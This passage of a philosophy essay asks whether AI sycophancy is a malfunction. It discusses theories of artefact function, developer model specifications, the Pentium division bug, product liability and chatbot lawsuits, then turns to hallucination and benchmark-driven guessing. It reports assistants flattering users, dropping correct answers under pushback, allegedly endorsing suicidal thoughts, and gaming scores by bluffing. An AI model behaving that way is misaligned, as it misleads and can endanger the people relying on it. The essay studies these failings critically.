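On this account, prevalence can matter indirectly because it affects what people have good reason to believe. If nearly every model abandoned nearly every answer when challenged, no informed person could expect a model to keep its answer. Keeping it would then no longer be a function relative to the plan, and abandoning it would not be a failure to perform that function. This is a mild form of the epidemic problem. Current models are far from that point, since Gupta and colleagues found that abandoning answers was a minority behaviour. A user can therefore still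 reasonably believe that a model is able to keep a correct answer.

Flattery itself could be the function relative to some other plan only if the company could openly pass that plan on to users. It could not do so with a novelist who wants to know whether her manuscript is any good. Praise reassures her only if she thinks it is an honest opinion, and she would stop believing it if the company told her that the assistant will praise the book whatever it is like. Many of the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, who described flattering models as objective, were in her position. By contrast, someone who asks for encouragement before a job interview knows what he is getting, and it may help him anyway. Houkes and Vermaas's theory therefore gives us a fairly good way to tell encouragement from sycophancy.

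### Functions without intentions

The American philosopher Beth Preston thinks a type of artefact has a proper function if people keep reproducing it because earlier examples had a certain effect. She thinks it is a mistake to start from intentions when explaining function. A designer who draws a new spoon, for example, does not decide what spoons are for, because people settled that long before.

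Functions can also change without anyone deciding that they should. People used to buy pipe cleaners to clean pipes, but children now make animals out of them. Manufacturers noticed what customers were doing and made more of what they bought, including fluffy coloured pipe cleaners that a smoker wouldn't want.

Preston's view resembles the selected-effect account, but it bases a product's function on why people keep making and using it, not on what its training rewarded. If companies keep making assistants partly because earlier ones flattered their users, flattery could be a function of assistants even if every developer sincerely denied wanting it. Of the theories of artefacts considered here, Preston's is probably the most favourable to the claim that sycophancy is a function.

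Still, the claim that flattery is a function of these products would need evidence that it helps explain why companies keep making them. The products also write code, translate letters and answer questions, and people might have bought them for those uses alone. A trait that makers reproduce only because they have not managed to remove it does not gain a function by being reproduced.

Preston also discusses phantom functions, which are purposes that things are made and used for but don't serve. People have made charms against bad luck for thousands of years, although the charms don't work. Objective advice about a quarrel could be a phantom function of some assistants, since users come back for it and think they are getting it. Someone could reply that the real function is reassurance, because that is what the product supplies, but users would not accept this description, just as the owner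 of a lucky charm would not agree that it is for decoration.

A drawback of Preston's theory is that a new kind of thing has no proper function until people start to reproduce it. The first failed aeroplane would not have had the function of flying, and the first chat assistant would have had no proper function, whatever its designers wanted.

### Parts that nobody designed

Intentions apply most easily to the whole product. Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that people build or operate software "for a specific purpose", and that we can always understand it in terms of its design and goals, however complicated the details are. This seems right about an assistant as a whole. But training produced the circuits inside a language model, and nobody decided what they are for in the way that an engineer decides what a car's fuel pump is for.

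We can assign functions to such parts without referring to intentions. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is whatever it does that helps to explain some capacity of the system containing it. For example, pumping is the heart's function in an explanation of how the body circulates blood, regardless of how the heart came to be there. Philosophers call these causal-role functions.

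Researchers can find causal-role functions in a network by altering parts of it and seeing what changes. If a circuit turns signs of the user's opinion into agreement, that is its function in an explanation of how the model keeps users happy. But in an explanation of how the model answers factual questions, other circuits have functions, and this one may appear only as interference.

Cummins's theory does not specify which capacity the model is supposed to have, so it gives no account of malfunction. If the spam filter in Ferrario's example of an email system stops blocking spam, it no longer helps explain how the system keeps out spam, because the system no longer keeps it out. It now helps explain how the system delivers everything. We call the filter faulty only because we already think the system should keep spam out. Garson's minimal sense of "function", on which a crushed kneecap has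 not malfunctioned, has the same limitation.

The other option is to derive the functions of parts from people's intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 philosophy conference, reports a 2024 argument against this by the philosopher Hurshman. He argues that engineers can give a component a function by intention only if they have beliefs about what that component does. They have no such beliefs about the components of an opaque network, so those components don't get functions from the engineers' intentions. If Hurshman is right, an assistant can malfunction even when none of its circuits is malfunctioning.

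The conference paper replies that intentions can give functions to components indirectly. An AI system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next token. A component then has the function of doing whatever it does to contribute to the system's deployment function, whether or not anyone knows the component exists.

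The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted harbour walls that would survive the sea. According to the paper, the minerals therefore had the function of forming those structures.

This is persuasive. Cooks used yeast to make bread long before anyone knew it was alive, and it would be odd to say that yeast acquired its function only when people discovered this. The reply also avoids two problems with selected effects. We don't need to know how a commercial model was trained to identify its functions, and a network with randomly set weights would acquire functions as soon as people used it for something.

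But the theory may not count a sycophantic circuit as malfunctioning. Suppose a circuit produces only agreement, in an assistant that people use only to get accurate answers. The circuit contributes nothing to that use, so it has no deployment function to fail at. The fault would belong to the assistant as a whole, or to whatever circuit should have stopped the assistant from changing its answer.

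Parts that do not contribute raise another problem. If a part has a function only because it contributes to the system's purpose, a part that fails to contribute seems to have no function. The paper avoids this by saying that a part malfunctions if it fails to make its "characteristic contribution". A circuit that usually keeps correct answers but fails on this occasion clearly malfunctions by this definition. But "characteristic" sounds a lot like "typical". If such circuits had never worked in any model, the definition would give us no reason to call them broken, though we could still call the assistant broken.

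### What developers say they intend

The two companies whose assistants have come up most often here have published what they intend. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the version of 12 February 2025, which Moore (2026) quotes, OpenAI wrote that the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" and that it may politely push back when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's best interests. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI wanted future versions to be more like "a firm sounding board" than "a sponge that doles out praise".

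Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". Moore also quotes Anthropic's so-called "soul document", which the company used in training. It tells Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and treats vague answers meant to placate people as a violation of honesty. It also tells Claude to avoid sycophancy, and not to encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest.

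Askell and colleagues write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. If so, it differs from the many company statements that have no effect on products, and the intention it states is part of what produces the model, as Millikan's theory requires.

The dates of these statements matter too. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) points out that we cannot observe intentions directly, and that "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or a result somebody would have endorsed. Unless we settle which intention matters before we know the outcome, we can describe almost any harm afterwards as "unintended". Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time.

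OpenAI rejected sycophancy in writing ten weeks before it released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew because the model flattered users. When the company called the result a mistake, it was therefore relying on an intention it had already stated.

Both companies revise their documents, so we may need to decide which version applies. Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, for example, links to an edition of 27 October 2025. The version in force when developers trained and released a model seems the right one for judging whether it turned out as they intended. If a company rewrote its specification tomorrow to endorse flattery, that wouldn't show that it had intended last year's flattery.

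Ferrario holds that two AI systems of the same kind are the same system if they have the same technical function, are judged by the same criteria of trustworthiness and meet those criteria to a compatible degree. On this view, retraining that made an assistant much less trustworthy would replace it with a different system. That wouldn't excuse the retraining, because the new system would have the same job and do it worse.

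### From conduct to intention

If a company knowingly releases an assistant that flatters people, and makes money from the flattery, it may seem that the company must intend it, whatever the company has published.

Intending flattery is different from foreseeing or tolerating it. A company *intends* flattery if flattery is one of its goals or a means to one. It merely *foresees* flattery if it expects it as a side effect. It *tolerates* flattery if it foresees it and could reduce it, but accepts it for the sake of something else, such as an earlier release. Similarly, a dentist foresees the noise of the drill, and tolerates it if a quieter drill would cost too much, but does not intend it.

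Developers can hardly deny that they foresee some sycophancy, since they measure it themselves and others describe it for a general audience. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, for instance, warns of feedback loops in which an assistant keeps validating the views of people who talk to it for a long time.

A company can foresee that its AI system will misbehave, and profit from the misbehaviour, without intending it. An undertaker knows people will die and earns a living from it, but does not intend their deaths. Profit does give the company a motive, which is a reason to look for further evidence of intention.

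A better test comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who stresses the role of intentions in planning. People who intend something look for ways to bring it about, and try again if it doesn't happen. So we can ask what the company would do if the flattery disappeared and nothing else changed. Its staff intend the flattery if they would try to bring it back, but not if they would be pleased or indifferent.

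Anthropic retrained Claude to flatter users less when giving relationship advice. According to *Anthropic Reduces Claude's Flattery in Relationship Advice* (ypyl, 2026), Claude had sometimes agreed uncritically with one side or mistaken friendly behaviour for romantic interest. A company that wanted this flattery would be unlikely to train against it. Some of it remained after the retraining, and Anthropic may have tolerated it or may not have known how to remove it.

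Because sycophancy is common, it is harder to infer from a model's release that the company intended it to flatter. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 100 companies want their models to flatter, and all 10 release a flattering model. The other 90 try to avoid flattery, but it is so hard to remove that 72 of them release a flattering model too. Only 10 of the 82 companies with flattering models, or about 12%, intended the flattery. If fewer companies had failed to avoid it, that share would be higher, and a flattering release would be better evidence of intention.

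Suppose all 82 companies are offered a free fix with no side effects. If 90% of those that want flattery refuse it, and 5% of the others refuse through inertia, we would expect about 12.6 refusals, 9 of them (71%) from companies that intend the flattery. Refusing a good fix is therefore much stronger evidence of intent than releasing a flawed model. Real fixes usually have drawbacks, though, and a company may refuse one because it makes the model slower or unpleasantly cold.

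A harder case is a company that releases whichever version of its AI system brings the most users back. Its staff intend to raise the return rate, and flattery happens to raise it. Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta but not to marry his mother, because he did not know she was his mother. Staff who don't know that flattery explains the result likewise do not intend to flatter users. If they find out and keep the version because flattery works, they do intend it, since it is now their chosen means of raising the rate. If they deliberately avoid finding out, they may not intend the flattery, but their ignorance does little to excuse them.

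The everyday use of "intentionally" can mislead us here. In a 2003 experiment, Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and saying that he doesn't care. Of those asked, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and he cared just as little, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. So people who say that a company flatters its users intentionally may be expressing blame as much as describing the company's plans.

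Whether a company tolerates a behaviour also has no direct bearing on whether that behaviour is a function. Kettle makers tolerate the noise of boiling, but the noise is neither a function of the kettle nor a malfunction. Flattery is worse than the noise because it can interfere with what the makers intend. Expecting some failures doesn't make them part of the function either. A factory may sell light bulbs knowing that 2% of them won't work, but those bulbs are still faulty.

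### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Some people would consider this focus on intentions naive. They can cite Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. His maxim was that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer thought that observable facts were a better starting point than good intentions. He added that it is pointless to claim that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do.

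Applied to assistants, the maxim seems to settle the matter quickly. They flatter people, so flattering people is their purpose.

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in April 2025, and an online debate followed. He argued that it has absurd results if taken literally. The purpose of a hospital that cures two thirds of its cancer patients would be to cure two thirds of them, and the purpose of a city's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide. Defenders replied that nobody should take the maxim so literally. They read it as a warning against excusing a system by its official aims when it keeps producing the same bad results and the people in charge keep it going.

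Alexander is right about the maxim, taken literally. An assistant answers questions, uses electricity, makes spelling mistakes and flatters people, and the maxim gives us no way to tell which of these are its purposes. If all of them were, no system could ever fail at its purpose, and we would be back to the sense of "function" in which nothing can malfunction.

The defenders' version is more useful but supports a weaker conclusion. If a bad result persists for years and the people in charge could easily stop it but don't, their stated aims probably aren't the ones that guide them. This is the same test of the refused fix, which provides evidence about intentions and so cannot replace them.

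We also have to decide which system the maxim is about. What the model does includes flattering people, but if the system also includes the company, what it does includes measuring the flattery, training against it and, in OpenAI's case, withdrawing an update. Beer's remark about constant failure doesn't clearly apply, because assistants answer many questions correctly.

### When intentions conflict

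In the cases so far, developers wanted accuracy and flattery got in the way. Kerns argues in *Selling Sycophancy* that in companion apps, by contrast, sycophancy is "the value proposition", because people pay to feel known and to avoid resistance. He suggests that engagement figures for these apps may largely measure how reliably the AI says yes. This is a commentator's opinion, and he offers no measurements to support it, but some products may well fit the description.

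If the makers of a companion app intend it to agree with its users, then agreeing with them is one of its functions. The same trained model could then be working properly in the companion app and malfunctioning in a research tool, just as a motor that is too weak for a drill may be fine in a fan.

But Kerns may be wrong about what such a product is for. A user who tells his companion that he is worthless wants warmth, not agreement, and warmth sometimes requires contradicting him. Even where agreement is the function, we can still object to it, just as we can object to a slot machine that works as its designers intend while it empties somebody's bank account. Gabriel and colleagues hold that relationships with assistants should benefit people, preserve their autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement. A companion app could fail to meet all three standards without malfunctioning.

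Users may also want flattery from an assistant whose developer forbids it. OpenAI settles such conflicts by ranking instructions by authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, gives the order as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. The platform is OpenAI, and a "developer" here is a business that builds a product on OpenAI's model. A guideline is a default that a user can change. If the rule against flattery were a guideline, the model should give a user only praise when asked to, but if it were a platform rule, the model should refuse.

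The definition of a deployment function does not include such a ranking. It covers whatever people design, deploy *or* use a system to do, so an assistant could have both the function of flattering a particular user and the function of flattering no one. The definition seems too permissive. People open paint tins with screwdrivers, but a screwdriver that bends when used this way is not defective. On Houkes and Vermaas's account, this is because the manufacturer never passed on a plan for opening tins. By the same reasoning, one user's wish for praise doesn't give an assistant a function that it can fail to perform.

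On Preston's view, a very common use may become a function, as craft work did for pipe cleaners. Reassurance could become a function of AI assistants if millions of people turned to them for it and companies kept making them for that reason. This would depend on how many people wanted the reassurance and whether it kept the product on the market, not on how many models flattered their users.

A company's stated aims may differ from the ones it acts on. A commenter quoted in a discussion of *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* suggested that a company could publish one specification and secretly follow another, or train its internal models to serve its shareholders. The commenter was asking for transparency and did not claim that OpenAI had done this.

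The theories would disagree about a printer that its manufacturer secretly designed to stop printing after two years. On the simple designer view, the printer is working properly when it stops. Its owner would say that it has broken, and Houkes and Vermaas can agree with her, because the plan the company gave her was for printing. Similarly, if a company sold an assistant as an honest adviser but secretly tuned it to flatter, the assistant would do what its designers intended but fail at the job the company had led people to use it for.

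## Failures shared by every copy of a product

When every unit of a product has the same fault, there is no fault-free unit to compare them with. Engineers meet such faults fairly often and don't seem puzzled by them. A well-documented case is the division error in Intel's Pentium processor, which became public in 1994.

### The Pentium division error

Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, was using several computers to add up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers. In October 1994 he noticed that the results from a Pentium and an older Intel 486 differed by far more than rounding could explain. He traced the difference to reciprocals such as 1/824633702441, which the Pentium had calculated incorrectly.

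Nicely's *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011) describes how he looked for the cause of the error. He first suspected his compiler, the program that translated his code into machine instructions, but the error also appeared in another programming language and in a spreadsheet. A colleague's Pentium, with a motherboard from a different manufacturer, gave the same wrong answer, and so did one on display in an office supply shop. Machines with a 486 chip did not. By 22 October he was certain that the fault was in the Pentium chip.

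When other Pentiums gave the same wrong answer, Nicely concluded that the fault was in Pentiums generally and not just in his own. If only his machine had been wrong, he could reasonably have blamed a damaged chip. The prevalence of the error helped show where the fault lay, but it did not make the wrong answer acceptable as normal behaviour for a Pentium.

The Pentium divided roughly as people do long division, one digit at a time, but looked up each digit in a table. It could recover from a digit that was slightly too large because the next digit could be negative, just as 29 in decimal can be written as 30 − 1. But five cells of the table that should have contained 2 contained 0, and the procedure could not recover from an error that large. Divisions rarely used those cells, so only about one random division in 9 billion went wrong. In the worst case known, the Pentium gave 4195835/3145727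 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

Accounts of the cause differ. According to *Core Technologies* (1995), a magazine article from the time, an engineer prepared a correct table, but a faulty script left out five of its 1,066 entries when transferring it to the chip's circuitry, and nobody checked the result. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table by examining the chip under a microscope, attributes the error to a mathematical mistake. Intel's engineers put one boundary of the table in the wrong place, which left out 16 entries, only five of which mattered.

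Whether the script or the mathematics was to blame, the chips matched the circuit layout that Intel sent to be manufactured, so the factory made them correctly. They departed from the table that the engineers had worked out only if the script was to blame. No Pentium was worse at dividing than any other, but all of them failed at something they were meant to do, since the Pentium was supposed to follow a standard that requires division to be accurate to the last digit.

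A copy that departs from its design is different from a design that fails its purpose. We can detect a bad copy by comparing it with the design or with other copies, and we can replace it with a good one. If the design itself is bad, every copy has the same fault, so comparing copies doesn't reveal it and replacing one with another doesn't fix it. When one of Intel's chips had a faulty design, the company had to make a revised version.

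The two kinds of fault can also occur together, when a weakness in the design makes only some copies fail. Some early versions of another Intel processor, the 386, made mistakes in 32-bit multiplication at certain temperatures and voltages because the layout left too little electrical margin. Intel marked the good chips with a double sigma and sold the bad ones labelled for 16-bit software only. A relabelled chip that ran 16-bit software properly was arguably not faulty, because Intel no longer sold it for anything else.

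Intel's main defence of the Pentium was that the error was rare. It estimated that a typical user would encounter it once in 27,000 years, which implies about 900 divisions a day. IBM, which had a competing processor, thought some customers might encounter it every few days. The frequency depends on what people use their computers for. A program that did a million random divisions a second would hit an error about every two and a half hours. Nicely's view about ordinary users largely matched Intel's. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy, but in December it gave in and offered replacements to everyone, at a cost of $475 million.

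Every early chip had the error, but it affected extremely few of their divisions. Sycophancy follows a similar but much less extreme pattern, in that it is more common among models than among their replies. A low rate can be a good reason to think that a fault doesn't matter much, but it would be odd to excuse the fault further because every chip has it.

### Whether software can malfunction

Copies of a program are even more alike than chips from one factory. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that software can therefore hardly malfunction. In their terms, a thing *dysfunctions* if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than we can justifiably expect of its type, as a cracked windscreen wiper does when it leaves the glass dirty. It *misfunctions* if using it has unwanted and avoidable side effects, even if it does its job, as when a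 camera takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the user.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A copy dysfunctions only if it does worse than we can expect of its type.
2. All copies of a program follow the same instructions, so if one copy does worse than the others, the hardware is to blame.
3. So no copy of a program can dysfunction.
4. A copy misfunctions only if normal copies don't have the same side effects. But they do, so no copy can misfunction either.
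5. A program *as a type* can misfunction, if a comparable program could do the same job without the side effects.

In 2008, an update to the online game *EVE Online* stopped several thousand computers from starting up because it used a file with the same name as one the operating system needed. Floridi and colleagues would say that no copy of the update misfunctioned, since every copy was alike, and that the fault lay in the design. Similarly, if a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them, each copy adds correctly. The programmer has made a mistake, but on this view the software has not malfunctioned.

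Step 5 depends on what counts as avoidable. Floridi and colleagues argue that an oven that scorches the kitchen floor is misfunctioning because the scorching is avoidable, meaning that a comparably useful alternative is available without extraordinary effort. They reject the explanation that scorching is a misfunction, and pollution from petrol cars is not, because most ovens don't scorch the floor while all petrol cars pollute. They add that pollution may come to count as a misfunction as clean cars become widely available at similar prices. Their test is close to Hausman's standard of what is readily attainable. By the same standard, flattery becomes a misfunction once developers can build an equally useful assistant without it, even if most of them haven't done so.

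A referee asked Floridi and colleagues to imagine a world with only one word processor, which restarts every time the user performs a certain operation. This is in effect the epidemic objection, applied to a program instead of human eyes. Floridi and colleagues reply that we can compare the program with a *possible* one that meets the same requirements without restarting.

This is a sensible reply, but it undermines their claim that software cannot dysfunction. The comparison with a possible program relies on a specification of what word processors should do. If we can use a specification to show that the only program of its kind has an unwanted side effect, we can also use one to show that a program fails at its main job, as the program that adds instead of multiplying does. For hardware, Floridi and colleagues allow a similar judgement, saying that if every camera of one model failed to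 take pictures, we could call the model dysfunctional by comparison with cameras in general. We could also call the Pentium dysfunctional by comparison with processors in general, and it is hard to see why programs should be exempt.

A product can fail even when its designer is to blame, as when a bridge fails because of an engineer's mistake. The designer's blame may be one motive for not counting failures shared by every copy of a product as malfunctions. Fagerberg (2022), in *Why Mental Disorders are not Like Software Bugs*, counts software design errors as dysfunctions in the sense that the software does not produce the effects its designer intended.

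de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, attack the claim that every software failure is due to either hardware or a design error. They argue that this claim presupposes that engineers have complete control over what a machine does. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault in it, and many other people and processes have a hand in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore vary in undesirable ways without a hardware failure or a design error.

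### Trained models

The argument that software always follows its design is more plausible for an ordinary program than for a trained model. A programmer writes each instruction to make the machine do something, so the code is at least a statement of what the machine should do. A model's weights are not such a statement. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) explains that such systems learn from statistical associations in data instead of relying on explicitly coded theories.

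One of their examples is a medical image classifier that learned a shortcut, relying on a non-medical clue to the right answer that happened to be in its training images. If the weights determined what the classifier was supposed to do, it would be working properly when it followed the clue and misdiagnosed a patient. Nobody who bought it to diagnose patients would accept this.

A trained model can therefore fail to do what it is supposed to do, and sycophancy may be a dysfunction, a misfunction or both. If an assistant is meant to inform people, giving up a correct answer about rice is a dysfunction, because the assistant fails to do its job. Giving the correct answer with undeserved praise for the question is more like a misfunction, an unwanted side effect.

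The claim about copies is stronger. Two people using the same version of an assistant use the same weights. It may tell one "China" and the other "India" because its output is partly random, but neither person has a worse copy. Floridi and colleagues make a similar point about a missile, which can be in perfect working order and still miss its target.

A company can also get several models from one design by training each separately instead of copying finished weights. Suppose it runs the same training procedure five times, starting each time from different random weights. Four of the resulting models keep about 90% of their correct answers when a user objects, and the fifth keeps 60%. The fifth resembles a badly made chip, because the procedure normally produces something better. If all five keep 60%, the procedure is at fault. A company that can afford only one run may be unable to tell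 which kind of fault it has. But sycophancy occurs in models that many developers trained separately, so it is very unlikely to be bad luck in individual runs. Its prevalence suggests that the fault is in how the models are trained, as the Pentium's was in its design.

Fagerberg's analysis of software bugs helps identify what is at fault. She mainly asks whether a mental disorder can occur without a brain disorder, as a bug can occur in a computer with sound hardware. In an example she takes from the philosopher David Papineau, a word processor deletes text whenever the user tries to double-space it. This happens on both a PC and a Macintosh, though neither machine is faulty.

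Fagerberg argues that a thing dysfunctions only when it fails to do something that is one of its functions. People cannot fly by flapping their arms, but this is not a dysfunction, because arms are not for flying. Likewise, when a word processor fails to double-space text, the hardware fails to do so too, but double-spacing is not one of the hardware's functions, since its designers may never have thought about word processing. It is a function of the software, because programmers chose it when they wrote the code. On her account, the mind has no separate stage like the writing of code. Evolution and learning act directly on the brain, so a failure of a mental function is always a failure of a brain function too.

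A sycophantic model can run on chips that work perfectly, just as a faulty word processor can, because nobody designed the chips to resist flattery. But a model's relation to its own weights is more like a mind's relation to a brain. Training adjusts the weights directly, without anyone first writing the model's behaviour down as instructions. So if training gave the model the function of keeping correct answers, that function belongs to the weights, and we could not say that the weights were fine and only the model's behaviour had gone wrong.

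If an assistant's function instead comes from what designers or users intend, the assistant could fail to meet its developer's written specification even if its weights are exactly what training selected. The specification exists separately from the weights, as a program's code exists separately from the hardware.

### Defects in product liability law

Courts also deal with faults that every unit of a product shares. Many US courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The *Restatement* describes three categories of defect, each with its own legal standard: manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings.

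CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reproduces the text of section 2, under which a product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design", however careful the maker was. Such a product is a faulty copy of its design. A design defect affects the whole product line, so a court cannot establish it by comparing one unit with another. *Restatement Third, Torts* explains that in most design cases the injured person must show that a safer, reasonable alternative design was available when the product was sold. Nobody needs to have sold a product with the alternative design, so a court can find a design defective even if every competitor uses the same one. The requirement to show an alternative resembles Floridi and colleagues' condition that a misfunction must be avoidable.

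Some states use a different test, under which a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted this test in favour of weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. How common a fault is could matter more under the expectations test, because people may stop expecting better if every version of a product has it.

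American courts have also considered whether a company can defend itself by pointing out that everyone in its industry does the same. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. The tugs' owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand answered that common practice is usually prudent, but that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. He wrote that some precautions are so important that leaving them out is inexcusable even if everyone does it.

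This clearly rejects the legal form of the argument from prevalence, although the facts were less extreme than the principle. Some tugs did carry radios, and Hand noted that there was no settled custom either way. The case also concerned a tug owner's duty of care, not product design. But the reasoning is easy to apply to AI. If all AI companies release assistants that flatter people, this may show that flattery is hard to avoid, but it doesn't show that the companies took enough care.

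### The chatbot lawsuits

Several recent lawsuits claim that a chatbot's design is defective because of how it treats users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida family sued over the death by suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot on the role-playing site Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal court allowed the family's claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, however, whether a chatbot counts as a product was still an open question after the ruling. The case settled before the court decided whether the design was defective. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta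 and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports that the terms are secret and the companies did not admit liability.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a San Francisco case, the family of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at age 16, alleges that ChatGPT failed to disengage when it should have. The Nation reports that the family also alleges in court filings that ChatGPT told him he did not owe his parents his survival.

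In February 2026 a California court ordered the coordination of twelve lawsuits against OpenAI. The order determines only how the courts will handle the cases, not who is right. According to National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design" and that it reinforced users' delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service". If the court agrees, the product liability claims may fail, because product liability law covers products, not services. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October 2026. None of these accounts reports a ruling on whether sycophancy makes a chatbot defective.

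A social media verdict may influence these cases. In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman whose mental health had suffered from her use of Instagram and YouTube as a child. Harrison Dupré (2026) explains in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* that her case was about design features such as infinite scroll, not what other users had posted. Both companies said they would appeal.

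The verdict also shows that a legal defect need not be a malfunction. Infinite scroll presumably kept people scrolling, as its designers wanted. If an assistant's makers intend it to flatter people, a jury could likewise find the design defective because it works as intended.

A malfunction also does not always lead to liability. The Restatement covers harm to people and property, so a wrong digit in a spreadsheet caused by a chip's division error would usually not be enough. The kind of harm that counts also varies by state. Mondaq describes an online gambling case in which a federal court dismissed claims about addiction because New York law requires a physical injury. An assistant that flattered someone into a disastrous decision might therefore make its developer liable in one state but not in another.

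Courts can decide who is responsible for harm under product liability law without a theory of function. If the Raine family won its claim of defective design, the verdict would establish that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT differently, but not whether ChatGPT had failed to do what it was supposed to do or had done exactly what its training selected for.

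## Hallucination and reward hacking judged by the same accounts

Sycophancy might be an unusual case, so this section applies the same theories of function to two other common failings that have little to do with pleasing the user. Hallucination is the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently. Reward hacking is scoring well on a task in a way that the person who set it did not want.

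### Whether a chatbot is supposed to tell the truth

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of hallucination. They asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

In 2024, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued that "hallucination" is the wrong word for chatbots' false answers. According to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, they reasoned that chatbots merely predict the next word from patterns in their training data, so they are indifferent to truth. They concluded that chatbots produce bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk by somebody who doesn't care whether it is true.

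This implies a model that makes up a birthday is not malfunctioning. On their view, its function is to produce text that reads as if a person had written it, and "3 July" fits that description as well as the correct date would. They add that a chatbot produces true and false statements by the same process, so nothing unusual happens when it gets something wrong.

The point about the process proves little, since a stopped clock is broken even though the same process makes it right twice a day and wrong the rest of the time. The claim about function is more serious, and it is plausible for a base model. But *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that later training can select internal states because they contribute to truthfulness, which makes truth part of the standard those states have to meet.

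The Glasgow philosophers also accept that errors would be minor if a chatbot only had to mimic conversation, but are a serious problem if companies want it to replace a search engine or assist doctors. Companies now sell assistants for purposes like these, so getting facts right is one of their deployment functions.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns regular patterns such as spelling very well, but no pattern connects people with their birthdays. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This is because a model that has seen too little evidence spreads its probability over many dates, nearly all of them wrong.

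Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never scores worse than "I don't know", even when the model picks a birthday at random and *p* is 1/365.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold that the examiner chooses. A guess then earns, on average,

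*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. A model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it if a mistake costs one point, since 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but not if a mistake costs three, since 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

The choice of scoring rule can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about this research, compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On ordinary scoring, the older model is two points ahead. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions, the newer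 one scores −4, and a model that declined every question would score 0.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They call this an "epidemic" of penalising uncertainty, though it affects the tests and not the models. Someone could use an argument from prevalence to defend benchmarks that reward bluffing as normal, but their being normal would not help a hospital find out which model it can trust.

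### Selection for guessing

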